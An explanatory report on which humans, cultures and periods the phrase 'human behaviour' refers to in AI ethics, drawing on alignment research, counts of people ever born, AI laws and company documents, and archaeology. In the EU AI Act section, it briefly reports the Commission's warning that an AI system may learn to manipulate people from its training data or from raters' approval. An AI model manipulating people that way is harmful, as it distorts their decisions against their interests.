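# Whether "human behaviour" in AI ethics can be defined without favouring one culture or period

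## Which humans and which period the words "human behaviour" refer to

Laws, company policies and research papers on AI ethics call for AI systems that respect human values, learn from human behaviour or match human performance, but they seldom specify which humans. People have lived by foraging, farming and industry, under very different rules about family, property and authority. Philosophers and anthropologists have long asked whether anyone can define "human behaviour" without treating one culture or period as the standard. People who build AI systems now answer that question in practice, often without noticing.

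A woman of 26 might tell a chatbot that her parents have found a man they would like her to marry, and ask whether she should say yes. She has met him twice and likes him well enough, and nobody is forcing her. An instruction to "respect human values" would not settle how the chatbot should reply. One adviser would ask what she wants and treat her parents' opinion as advice. Another would treat the match as a decision for two families and ask what her parents know about him that she doesn't. Both would be relying on values that a great many people hold. Even if the chatbot is told to present both sides, somebody still has to decide which considerations come first and which ones need a defence.

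The chatbot is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers commonly refine such a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes it towards answers that human raters preferred. So the people who wrote the text and the people who rated the answers have already shaped the reply before the woman types anything.

### Behaviour, preference, norm and value

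Researchers call the task of making AI systems act in line with human values "value alignment". McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on it and found that definitions varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Some researchers define alignment as coordinating objective functions, the numerical goals that a machine maximises. Others define it as a broad ethical aim, and one group defines it as a preference among norms. Part of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish the four things that the marriage example separates.

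Behaviour is what people do, say and choose, as an observer could record it. For example, a woman agrees to a third meeting with a possible husband. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person may state or others may infer from her choices. The woman may prefer marrying this man to looking further. A norm is a rule that members of a group share about what they should or may do, and back with approval or blame. In her family, the norm may be that parents propose a husband and a daughter can decline. A value is something a person considers good, important or required, whether or not she acts on it, such as loyalty to parents or making one's own choices.

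Inferring one of these from another often fails. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, note that different values can lead to the same behaviour. The woman's "yes" might express duty, affection or a wish to leave home, and a log of her choices would look the same in each case. Inferring behaviour from values can fail too, because people with the same value can reach opposite conclusions. In one of the paper's examples, one person defends a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, while another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community.

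Time makes it even harder to infer people's values from their behaviour. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but, on a manager's instructions, withholds information from a client during negotiations. A system that observed her only during that week would misjudge her values. They also hold that behaviour shapes values, and McKinlay and colleagues extend this point to machines, whose actions may influence how human values develop. A chatbot that advises millions of people on marriage could change the values its makers use to evaluate it.

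### Three uses of the word "human"

When AI researchers call a system human-like or human-level, they compare its output with that of people who did the same task. Those people are the reference population, the group whose behaviour or values a claim about "humans" is based on. The claim applies only to that group unless someone shows that other people would have done much the same.

"Human behaviour" also refers to a source of evidence. Developers cannot list every situation in advance, so they try to learn what people want from what people do. Researchers call this value inference, and Tzeng and Dignum describe it in three steps: identify which values are at stake, estimate how much each person cares about each of them, and combine the estimates for a group. They count news articles and books as usable data alongside observed behaviour, so the humans referred to here are the people who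 produced the data.

When a policy requires an AI system to respect human values, "human" refers to the people owed respect, which includes everyone the system may affect. This use doesn't require a sample, because people who have never answered a survey or written anything still have a claim to consideration.

Arguments go wrong when they switch between these uses. A developer might train a model on raters' choices, report that it agrees with human judgement as often as a second panel of raters does, and conclude that it respects human values. Each step may be sound for the people involved in it, but the conclusion is about a far larger group. It is also a claim about values based on a finding about preferences.

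### Four places where privileging can enter

Favouring a culture or period means treating its behaviour as the standard for everyone without a reason that people from other cultures or periods could accept. A team that builds a planting adviser for Kenyan farmers has a good reason to study Kenyan farmers, and people elsewhere could accept it. But the team would be favouring those farmers if it published the results as a finding about how humans make decisions.

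Four questions help to find where this happens.

- Whom did the researchers study? Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the societies that supply most research participants, and whose members turn out to be unusual on many tasks. Language filters work in a similar way. McKinlay and colleagues searched only for papers in English, because they had no means of translating others, and so their account of how humans and machines should align draws on one language's literature. They are open about it.
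- What instrument did they use? A questionnaire that asks the woman how far she agrees that "people should choose their own spouse" already assumes a single chooser. Tzeng and Dignum recommend starting from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which rests on comparisons across many countries. They concede that it may oversimplify human values or overstate how universal they are.
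- How did they weight the answers? One vote per person gives populous countries most of the say, and one vote per country gives an Icelander far more than an Indian. Tzeng and Dignum call the choice a normative problem, which optimisation cannot settle alone.
- Which period did they take as normal? A language model learns from text, so people who left no writing contribute nothing to it directly. Recent text dates as well: a concrete rule that expresses a value today may not express it in fifty years.

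These questions apply to laws, excavations, field studies, experiments, surveys and training data, and this report considers each in turn. Weighting and period are the easiest to underrate, and basic demography shows how much they matter.

### An example with numbers: everyone ever born

The typical human could be a forager, a farmer or a member of an industrial economy, depending on the period. In the Palaeolithic, the period of stone tools before farming, everyone was a forager, living mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering. In the Neolithic, which began roughly 12,000 years ago, people in several regions took up farming and settled life. According to The Conversation's *Was agriculture the greatest blunder in human history?*, farming arose independently at least seven times, and most people were farming by 5,000 years ago. Industrial economies date from about 1750.

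The Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation in Washington, publishes the best-known count of all births. In PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* the total is about 117 billion since 190,000 BCE. PRB's staff choose a population for each of several benchmark years, assume steady growth in between, and apply a birth rate. If the population grows from P₀ to P₁ over T years, with b births per person per year, then

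births = b × T × (P₁ − P₀) / ln(P₁ / P₀)

If the population rises from 5 million in 8000 BCE to 300 million in 1 CE, with 80 births per thousand people a year, the formula gives about 46 billion births, which matches PRB's table. The table's rows add up to 9.0 billion births before 8000 BCE, 88.6 billion from then until 1750, and 19.5 billion from 1750 to 2022.

Births are not the only unit. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, multiply PRB's births by estimates of life expectancy to get years lived, about 3.7 trillion in all. The typical human changes with the unit:

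| What counts | Before 8000 BCE (foraging) | 8000 BCE to 1750 (mostly farming) | Since 1750 (industrial era) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in which humans existed | 94.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Births, from PRB | 7.7% | 75.7% | 16.6% |
| Years lived, from Fabiano and Clare | 8.7% | 66.7% | 24.6% |
| People alive in 2022 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same facts about the past support different descriptions of the typical human, depending on how we count. The typical human is a forager if we count by years of the species' existence, a farmer if we count everyone who has ever lived, and a member of an industrial or industrialising society if we count only people alive now.

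The column headings are rough, since many people still foraged after 8000 BCE and many still farm today. But even if everyone born between 8000 and 3000 BCE had foraged, about 9 billion people by PRB's method, farmers would still make up about two thirds of the total in the second row.

These population estimates are less reliable than their decimals suggest. Demographic data are missing for more than 99% of the human past. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, judged all the long-run estimates "surprisingly poor". He found that most of them adjust older guesses, and that one standard reference work based its figure for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of living gorillas. PRB's figure of nearly 8 billion births before 50,000 BCE comes from a single sociologist, Dudley Poston.

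One row of PRB's table also appears to be left over from an earlier edition. A copy of the 2002 edition, Gurteen's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, lists 1,137,789,769 births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, starting from a population of two. The current table starts the same period with two million people but lists exactly the same number of births. Using two million in the formula gives about 11 billion births for that row and raises the foragers' share of all births from 7.7% to about 15%.

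The birth rate has the opposite effect. A stable population with 80 births per thousand a year has a life expectancy of 12.5 years, whereas Fabiano and Clare cite averages above 30 for forager societies that anthropologists have studied. They still use PRB's births, so their totals for early periods are probably too high. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a self-published recount with no named author, assumes longer lives and estimates 66 billion births, with a range of 55 to 82 billion. Foragers account for 5% of them. By the recount's own account, its Palaeolithic populations are mostly guesses by an AI model, Claude, so it is weak evidence about foragers but a fair check on PRB's birth rates. A textbook table, Macmillan's *Paleolithic Era in Perspective*, starts from 80 billion people and splits them 12%, 68% and 20%. The total is uncertain by tens of billions, but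 farmers make up roughly 70% or more of it in all of these counts.

A different decision about who is human could overturn the result. Cohen (2014), in *Is the fraction of people ever born who are currently alive rising*, gives 50 to 150 billion as a plausible range for all births and calls the question of which ancestors count "ill-defined". PRB starts with *Homo sapiens*, but the genus *Homo* is some two million years old. If a million early humans were alive at any time, with 50 births per thousand a year (invented figures, used only to show the scale), they would add about 90 billion births before 190,000 BCE, and foragers would outnumber farmers. A much older claim, which Thingfinder's *90% of all humans who have ever lived were hunter gatherers* (2012) quotes from Peter Farb's book *Humankind*, counts from the earliest hominids. But Farb's percentages leave only about six billion farmers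 in all of history, and none of the later counts is close to that.

Even if "typical" means the midpoint of human history, the date depends on the source and on what is counted. In PRB's published table, half of all births had taken place by about 190 CE. Random Lives puts the midpoint around 1121. *The funnel of human experience* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2018) counts years lived since 50,000 BCE instead of births and puts it in 1309.

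The right weighting depends on its purpose. Eukaryote Writes Blog warns against using headcounts to reason about evolution, which works through generations regardless of how many people each one contains. Someone studying how natural selection shaped human minds therefore has reason to consider the long foraging past. But when the question is whom an AI system should respect, there is reason to start with the people it can affect, who do not include Palaeolithic foragers.

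Counting every life equally gives most of the weight to agrarian societies, and slavery was widespread in many of them. Fabiano and Clare estimate that people spent nearly a quarter of all life-years enslaved, though they stress how uncertain the figure is (their printed total of 850 million years must be a slip for 850 billion). This is a problem if values are inferred directly from behaviour, because nobody takes the prevalence of slavery as a reason for an AI system to respect it. The count also includes the enslaved, and a practice can be common among humans for thousands of years without being something they valued or that anyone should value now.

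Counting only living people also has a drawback, because it gives foragers almost no weight. A few forager societies remain, among them the Hadza of Tanzania and the Batek of Malaysia. An online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, cites the archaeologist Robert Kelly as observing that nearly all of them now rely in part on farmers, herders or industrial economies. They are contemporaries with their own claim to be heard, and they are imperfect substitutes for Palaeolithic people.

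## What AI laws, ethics documents and design research mean by "human"

The people who write rules for AI have had to use the word "human" without settling who the typical human is, and most never define it. They give it meaning indirectly, through lists of rights, legal tests and choices of research participants, which reflect a particular culture and period.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human behaviour part of a legal test. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort what people do. The Act has no definition of "behaviour", so much of the practical meaning comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025. On the Commission's reading, a regulator must establish four things:

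- Someone has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
- The system uses one of the banned techniques.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

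A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The test compares what a person did with what they would have done without the technique, so regulators can apply it without any view of how humans normally behave. Suppose a matchmaking company's chatbot falsely tells the woman from the earlier example that her suitor is about to marry someone else, and she accepts him that evening. A regulator would ask whether she would have accepted without the lie and whether the marriage is likely to harm her seriously, but wouldn't need to know whether most people marry for love or to please their families.

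But nobody can observe the choice she would have made, so the Commission points to EU consumer law. Under that law, an authority doesn't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour, only that it is likely to affect the decision of an "average consumer". The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 describes this person as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. The test therefore again relies on a reference population, in this case present-day shoppers in an EU country. That is sensible for a law about the European market, but it is a poor guide to how people in other places or periods make decisions.

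Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as those in advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The line between influence and manipulation therefore depends partly on the business practices and laws of present-day Europe. People from a society without advertising might draw it somewhere else.

The Commission also warns that a system may learn to manipulate without its makers intending it, because its training data contain many instances of manipulation or because human raters approve of manipulative answers. A developer who copies human behaviour faithfully could therefore produce a system that the Act forbids.

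The Commission is open about whose values it means. Its guidelines describe the ban as serving humanity and aligning AI with human agency and "EU values". The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), refers to risks to "European values and fundamental rights". Outsiders can reject European values for themselves and still see why a European law rests on them, but they would have more reason to object if the Commission had called the same values simply human.

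### Emotions that vary and emotions that don't

Cultural differences did influence the Act's rules on AI systems that infer emotions from faces, voices and other biometric data. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The European Commission's *Recital 44* gives reasons that include serious doubts about the science, partly because the expression of emotions varies considerably across cultures, across situations and even within one person.

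The drafters were less cautious about the emotions themselves. *Recital 18*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes happiness, anger, shame, contempt and amusement in its list of what an emotion recognition system detects, as if every society divided up feelings in this way. Experiments on facial expressions, discussed later in this report with the cross-cultural evidence, bear on both assumptions.

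The scientific doubts behind the ban also apply to uses it doesn't cover. If a camera can't reliably read anger in an employee's face, it can't reliably read it in a customer's face either. Yet outside work and education, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and regulates it rather than banning it. The drafters' reason is the imbalance of power between employers and staff or schools and pupils, which concerns harm and doesn't resolve the scientific problem. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act added two prohibitions and postponed the dates for the high-risk rules. The same guide states that recitals aren't binding on their own, although courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital's remark about cultural variation therefore helps explain the law but doesn't give anyone a right to a culturally tested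 system.

### UNESCO and the OECD

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It does not define "human", but it describes human dignity as the intrinsic and equal worth of each individual, regardless of race, sex, age, language, religion and other characteristics. Another passage describes people as interconnected, since "every human belongs to a greater whole". The Recommendation does not rank these two ideas. For the woman considering marriage, the passage on dignity would support her right to refuse, and the passage on belonging would support seriously considering her parents' views. A chatbot could strongly favour either idea and still comply with the Recommendation.

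The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, agreed its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles call on those who build and run AI systems to respect human rights and "democratic and human-centred values". The OECD lists these as including equality, freedom, dignity, the autonomy of individuals, privacy, fairness and internationally recognised labour rights. The list is easier to apply than the phrase alone, but it also shows more clearly which period the values come from. Hardly any state before the twentieth century gave all adults a vote, and the agrarian societies in which most people have lived had nothing like international labour rights. The list would therefore fail as a description of what humans have valued. It works better as a promise to people alive now, which is how governments use it.

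### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies also write documents of this kind and use them to shape their models directly. Anthropic trains its Claude models by having them criticise and revise their own responses using written principles (Fortune, 2026). An earlier set of these principles, published in 2023, drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One principle was to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. This was a well-meant attempt to correct a bias, but it treated non-Western people as an audience that might take offence at answers somebody else had written.

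Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models dates from 21 January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, puts its length at 84 pages. *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, expresses the hope that AI developers can help powerful models "embody the best in humanity". The word "best" implies that human behaviour as a whole is no guide and that somebody has to select from it. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, asks the models to act on "good values" and not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI.

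Askell and Carlsmith use "good" in its ordinary sense instead of defining it, and they regard the accumulated human record of culture, history and philosophy as a better ethical resource than anything they could write themselves. This modest position avoids committing to one company's list of values, but the record still favours some cultures and periods because it contains little from people who did not write. The ordinary meaning of an English word is also its meaning among English speakers, and translators have long argued over how well "ethical" or "harm" translates into other languages.

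In the late 2025 editions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI gave priority to human safety and human rights and told its models to describe significant viewpoints fairly when people disagree. But a fair summary of opinion on arranged marriage would be very different if it were based on surveying people in Lahore rather than Los Angeles.

### The same words in hundreds of documents

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents to find out whether the world agrees about AI ethics. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom. None came from African or South American countries, which were represented only through international bodies.

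*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) sorted the contents of 200 documents into 17 principles. About two thirds of the documents came from North America and Western Europe. Both teams searched in only a few European languages, so they probably missed guidelines written in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese. The reviews are good evidence of which words recur in the documents the teams could read, but much weaker evidence of how widely people around the world share the ideas.

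Even within the sample, the same word often stood for different things. Jobin and her colleagues reported substantial disagreement about how to interpret each principle, why it matters, whom it binds and how to put it into practice. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) quotes several definitions of that term. An EU document ties it to fundamental rights and human dignity, while researchers at IBM stress amplifying people's abilities without displacing them, and keeping humans in control. A benefits office that replaced its clerks with an automated system might satisfy the EU document if the system were accurate, explained its decisions and allowed appeals, but it would fail the IBM researchers' definition because it displaced the clerks.

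### Human behaviour as a benchmark

Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, sorts the uses of "human-centred AI" into four themes. One is supporting human skills without displacing them or violating rights, and another is giving systems "human-aligned" values such as transparency. In the third, researchers treat human behaviour as a benchmark and describe systems as human-like or human-level. In the fourth, they apply psychologists' methods to AI systems as though the systems were on an equal footing with people.

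She objects to the benchmark because a match between a machine's output and people's output is little evidence of how the machine or the people produced it. She proposes studying the relationship between a tool and its user instead. A tool may replace some mental work without affecting the user's skill, enhance the skill, or displace it and leave the user less able.

Her example of the calculator shows that the same device, doing the same sums, can affect people differently. An adult who can already do arithmetic saves time and loses nothing. A child who uses one before learning to add may never learn, which is why schools restrict calculators at that age. An engineer who reported only that the calculator exceeds "human performance" would miss this difference.

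The benchmark also changes over time. Guest discusses NASA's human computers, including Dorothy Vaughan, who calculated by hand until digital machines took over the work. Employers at the time tested and paid for skill at long calculations. Comparing a machine with today's office workers would set a lower standard than comparing it with those human computers, though the human brain has not changed.

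Guest's definition of AI is very broad. It includes any relationship in which a device seems to do some human mental work, so an abacus and an alarm clock can both qualify. Many readers will think this stretches the term too far, but her argument about benchmarks doesn't depend on the definition. That argument also doesn't make every comparison with people useless. A hospital, for example, has good reason to ask whether a system reads scans as well as its own radiologists.

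### Whom "the human" has left out

Some critics object to the word "human" itself. Drage argues in *Decoding digital prejudice* that people have used "the human" to impose some groups' values as universal while excluding everyone else. History supports her argument, since defenders of slavery and colonial rule often described the people they ruled as less than fully human. The French philosopher Michel Foucault went further in *The Order of Things* (1966), arguing that "man", understood as both the observer and the thing observed, is an invention of European thought from around the end of the eighteenth century. Earlier people thought of themselves as mortals, subjects or souls awaiting judgement. If he is right, a policy that puts "the human" at the centre adopts the outlook of one period.

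Excluded people have also used the word "human" to claim what others already had, so these histories don't show that the word must exclude. During the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta objected to "all men are born free and equal", and the final text has "all human beings".

Sutherlin (2023), in *Who is the human in the machine?*, asks for a change in AI research equivalent to the change in wording from "the rights of man" to "human rights". Since the 1950s, computer scientists and psychologists have described the mind as a computer and the computer as a kind of mind. In her view, an unnamed ideal human has shaped this comparison from the start. The early researchers and the people they studied came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, so the field's ideas about memory, logic and categories came from there too.

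Sutherlin illustrates the process with an experiment that the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett first ran in the 1920s. English-speaking participants read a translated story from the Chinook, a people of the Pacific Northwest, and later retold it from memory. They put events into a more linear order, changed who was speaking and dropped details that made no sense to them. She thinks designers do something similar when they build technology in a "producing culture" for people in a "culture of use".

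The experiment is a fair illustration of how people reshape unfamiliar material, but it falls far short of showing that computers would work differently, or better, if other cultures had designed them. Sutherlin mostly presents this idea as worth testing and leaves the test to others. Her two groups are also harder to separate now that Chinese companies build leading models of their own. Still, other researchers have partly answered her question about the unnamed human by counting who takes part in the studies.

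### Who takes part in design research

Most papers at two computing conferences focused on Western populations, according to often-cited figures repeated in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025). The share was 73% from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, and 84% from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

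Both figures come from earlier work and cover less than they appear to. The first is from *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen and colleagues, 2021), which counted the study findings based on Western participants. The Western countries concerned have less than 12% of the world's people, so they supplied about twenty times as many findings per person as the rest of the world. The second is from *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri and colleagues, 2023). It covers 128 papers, or about 31% of what the conference published in those years, because the others did not study people or did not make clear where the people lived. Of those 128, 63% drew only on participants from the United States.

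When researchers at this conference studied identifiable people, those people were nearly always Western and usually American. This does not mean that 84% of all research on fair computing is about Westerners. Other fields are less skewed toward the West. Zhou and colleagues cite a later count for ICWSM, a conference on social media research, where 37% of papers relied solely on Western data.

A designer who uses this research to learn what kind of explanation people find fair when a bank refuses them a loan will mostly learn what Americans think. The participants also all took part within a short period, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their habits with computers may already be out of date.

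### Ubuntu, Indigenous protocols and the case for vague words

Some writers would replace the usual picture of the human. Mhlambi (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, argues that Western philosophy tied being a person to being rational, that Europeans used this standard to deny full personhood to colonised peoples, and that AI research has inherited it as an ideal. He proposes starting instead from Ubuntu, a family of southern African ideas often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, a system can do wrong by damaging relationships, even if each user agreed to its terms. An adviser guided by Ubuntu would ask how the marriage would affect the woman's ties with her parents and the ties between the two families, but could still conclude that she should decline.

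Other African philosophers doubt that Ubuntu can serve this purpose. Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) argue in *The end of ubuntu* that it suited small, close-knit communities and fits modern societies badly. This objection about period applies equally to a European ideal of the independent citizen that predates recommendation algorithms.

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Jason Edward Lewis edited after workshops in Hawaiʻi, focuses more on particular places and communities than on a better general definition. Its contributors recommend starting with one community, in one place, whose own protocols would govern how people build a system and use its data. They also decline to speak for all Indigenous peoples. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis and three co-authors had drawn on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask whether people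 might owe AI systems something like the respect they owe to other non-human relations. That idea conflicts with the EU document that Guest quotes, which puts humans at the centre by giving them a "unique and inalienable moral status", a position that some traditions reject.

Local protocols work well where a community can control a system. They help less with a chatbot that serves hundreds of millions of people with one set of trained values, and its developers would still have to decide whose protocol applies when users' communities disagree.

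Defenders of broad wording reply that its vagueness made agreement possible. In 2019 the G20, whose members include China and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Those countries would hardly have all signed a precise account of democratic values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people accept a rule but disagree about the reasons for it. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2020) argues that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding between cultures blocks cooperation, relative to deep disagreement about values. It also argues that states can often cooperate on practical matters without first settling their principles.

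This reply is convincing for treaties and declarations, because states can sign now, argue about the meaning later and amend the text when they have learned more. A developer training a model is less able to wait, because the model will answer the woman's question this week even if the governing documents leave the meaning open.

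## What archaeology shows about Palaeolithic and Neolithic behaviour

AI policy writers have mostly left "human" undefined, but archaeologists have tried to define it. In the late 1980s they began listing the traits of "modern human behaviour" so that they could say when people started to act like us. The oldest writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, so claims about anyone who lived earlier rest on objects, bones, buildings and, more recently, DNA.

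### From a bead to a value

About 70,000 years ago, people at Blombos Cave in South Africa pierced seashells to make necklaces. Renfrew (2006), in *Becoming Human*, counts this among the "modern things" they were already doing. To learn what the wearers valued, an archaeologist has to infer an act from the object, a norm from the act and a value from the norm, with less certainty at each step.

Archaeologists can infer fairly safely what people did with an object. If shells all have holes in the same place, and the edges of the holes are worn smooth, somebody probably strung them. Archaeologists can check this by piercing and stringing fresh shells and comparing the wear under a microscope.

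The norm is harder to establish. Similar shells from several layers of a cave suggest a habit that people passed on for generations. But a habit is a norm only if people approve of those who follow it or blame those who don't, and archaeologists can't tell that from the shells. Perhaps every adult had to wear beads, or only married women could, or people wore them when they liked.

Inferring values from artefacts is mostly guesswork. Stibbard-Hawkes points out in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* that the Hadza of Tanzania traditionally made many of their necklaces as medical treatments, although we tend to think of necklaces as decoration or badges of identity. Ochre, a red mineral pigment, is just as ambiguous. In southern Africa, !Kung brides wore it as face paint and the /Xam used it to tan leather. An archaeologist who found only the ground mineral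 could easily mistake evidence of tanning for evidence of a wedding.

A lack of objects can also mislead. Hadza mourners may lay a body in a shallow hole or an anteater's burrow, sometimes facing a high mountain or the sunset, and leave the grave unmarked. They may also pull the dead person's hut down over the body. An excavator would find little sign of ceremony and might conclude that the Hadza gave little thought to death, although death matters a good deal in their cosmology.

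### A checklist from Upper Palaeolithic Europe

Archaeologists first worked out the sequence of Palaeolithic periods in Europe. Sites of the Upper Palaeolithic, roughly 40,000 to 10,000 years ago, contain cave paintings, ivory carvings, ornaments, bone tools and elaborate graves. Older European sites, where Neanderthals or still earlier humans lived, have much less of this. Modern people therefore seemed to have arrived with a complete set of new behaviours.

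*Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011), by the archaeologist John Shea, describes how this regional story became a global one. In the 1920s and 1930s, archaeologists trained in Europe applied the European sequence of periods to Africa and Asia, expecting it to fit. At a Cambridge conference in the late 1980s, researchers then presented the European change as a "human revolution" that separated modern people from everyone before them.

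The result was a checklist of traits. Meneganzin and Currie (2022), in *Behavioural modernity, investigative disintegration & Rubicon expectation*, list the usual ones: blades, tools made of several parts, worked bone and ivory, raw materials from far away, seasonal movement, art, musical instruments and personal ornaments. Archaeologists called a population "behaviourally modern" if its sites had evidence of these traits.

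Some thought the change was biological. Richard Klein, the best-known defender of this view, proposed that a genetic change around 50,000 years ago altered the brain and made fully modern behaviour possible. He places this genetic change in Africa, so his theory doesn't require Europeans to have become modern first. But geneticists have found no gene variant that swept through the whole species just before that date. One candidate, a variant of the FOXP2 gene associated with language, was later found in Neanderthal DNA.

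The checklist also had a logical flaw that favoured one region and period. Researchers had taken its entries from Upper Palaeolithic Europe, so Upper Palaeolithic Europeans were bound to pass, and people who lived well in other ways could fail. Tropical Africa was at a particular disadvantage because bone and antler tools seldom survive there.

### The African evidence

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, challenged the claim that modern behaviour arose suddenly, and almost everywhere at once, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. They showed that many supposedly European innovations had African precursors, which appeared at scattered times and places starting about 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. They argued that modern behaviour built up gradually in Africa, beginning with the origin of our species.

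They still used a list, however, which was much fairer to Africa but wasn't a standard for everyone. Its four headings were abstract thinking, planning depth, innovativeness and symbolic behaviour. The archaeologist Francesco d'Errico objected that they had still derived it from particular local records, chiefly African ones, without comparing a wide range of human societies.

In *Homo sapiens Is as Homo sapiens Was*, Shea (2011) rejected the concept of "behavioural modernity" altogether, arguing that it arose because Palaeolithic research began in Europe. He proposed studying behavioural variability instead, the range of ways in which people do things. Researchers can measure this variability without having to classify each group as modern or not.

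To measure it, Shea recorded which of five basic methods of striking stone, known as modes, were present at East African sites dating from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago. The modes range from knocking flakes off a pebble to making tiny blades for arrows and sickles. Shea found that methods came and went, and that the sites varied widely throughout the period. He did not find the steady accumulation or sudden burst of new methods that would be expected if people had become modern at some point.

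People in rural parts of eastern Africa still use the simplest method of making stone tools, knocking flakes off pebbles, when they need a sharp edge. The results can be indistinguishable from tools made about two million years ago by *Homo habilis*, an early relative of ours. Nobody would conclude that a farmer who does this has the mind of *Homo habilis*, and Shea asks archaeologists to be equally careful about inferring the minds of prehistoric people from their tools.

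Shea's test is good evidence against a sudden change in toolmaking in one region. It is weaker evidence about everything else, since people with the same tools can differ in how they marry or settle quarrels. Shea calls the five modes a crude instrument. He also acknowledges that stone technology varies more among recent peoples worldwide than in his African sample, though he attributes this to differences in how people lived rather than in what they were capable of.

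### Symbols as a test, and three peoples who might fail it

Other archaeologists responded to the flaws of long lists by choosing a single trait. In 2003 Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean argued that symbolic behaviour was the essential one. The usual evidence for it is beads, pigments and engravings, much of which comes from Africa.

Art shows that its makers could think symbolically, but people who left no art may have had the same ability. Similarly, most people who can write never publish a novel.

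Stibbard-Hawkes tested the inference on people whose abilities are not in doubt. He used near-complete inventories of the possessions of three African forager peoples, which ethnographers had compiled mainly in the twentieth century, and added his own observations to the Hadza inventory. The inventories covered 256 kinds of artefact made from 48 materials. He classed each material as durable or perishable and each artefact as symbolic or not, counting toys, musical instruments, ornaments and anything decorated as symbolic. He then estimated how likely an artefact was to contain at least one durable part.

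Iron, glass and plastic from traders last well, but Palaeolithic people had none of them. The percentages and the last row of this table therefore leave out artefacts with traded parts.

| | Hadza (Tanzania) | Mbuti (Congo) | G//ana (Botswana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of artefact in the inventory | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Chance that an artefact has a durable part | 17% | 8% | 24% |
| The same chance for symbolic artefacts | 13% | 6% | 34% |
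| Symbolic artefacts with a durable part | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Only seven kinds of symbolic artefact had a part that would last. One was a rattle whose shell fragments nobody would recognise as human work, and five contained beads, mostly of ostrich eggshell. The seventh was a Mbuti ritual trumpet, sometimes made from horn or tusk but more often from wood. Stibbard-Hawkes concludes that some published criteria would probably disqualify the Mbuti, even though they paint intricate designs on bark cloth and have rich traditions of ritual and music.

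One limit of the study is that it counts kinds of artefact, not the number of each kind. A camp that dropped hundreds of eggshell beads would be easy to identify, even if beads were the only symbolic objects to survive. Excluding traded goods may also slightly undercount durable artefacts, because iron has replaced stone in some tools. But a single fully modern people who would leave almost no sign of modern behaviour is enough to support the argument, and the Mbuti come very close.

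### Whether to keep "behavioural modernity"

Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence region by region in *The revolution that still isn't*. They found no point at which a complete "modernity package" appeared, and they call the concept "theoretically obsolete". Their findings also fit poorly with the gradual account of McBrearty and Brooks, because innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of little change. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout and attribute most of the variation to several interacting causes, especially how large and well connected populations were.

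Population size could affect which techniques survive. If only three people in a valley know how to make thread and all of them die in one bad winter, the valley loses thread and with it beads. In a large population with regular visitors, somebody else knows the technique or can learn it again. Groups with the same abilities can therefore produce very different objects.

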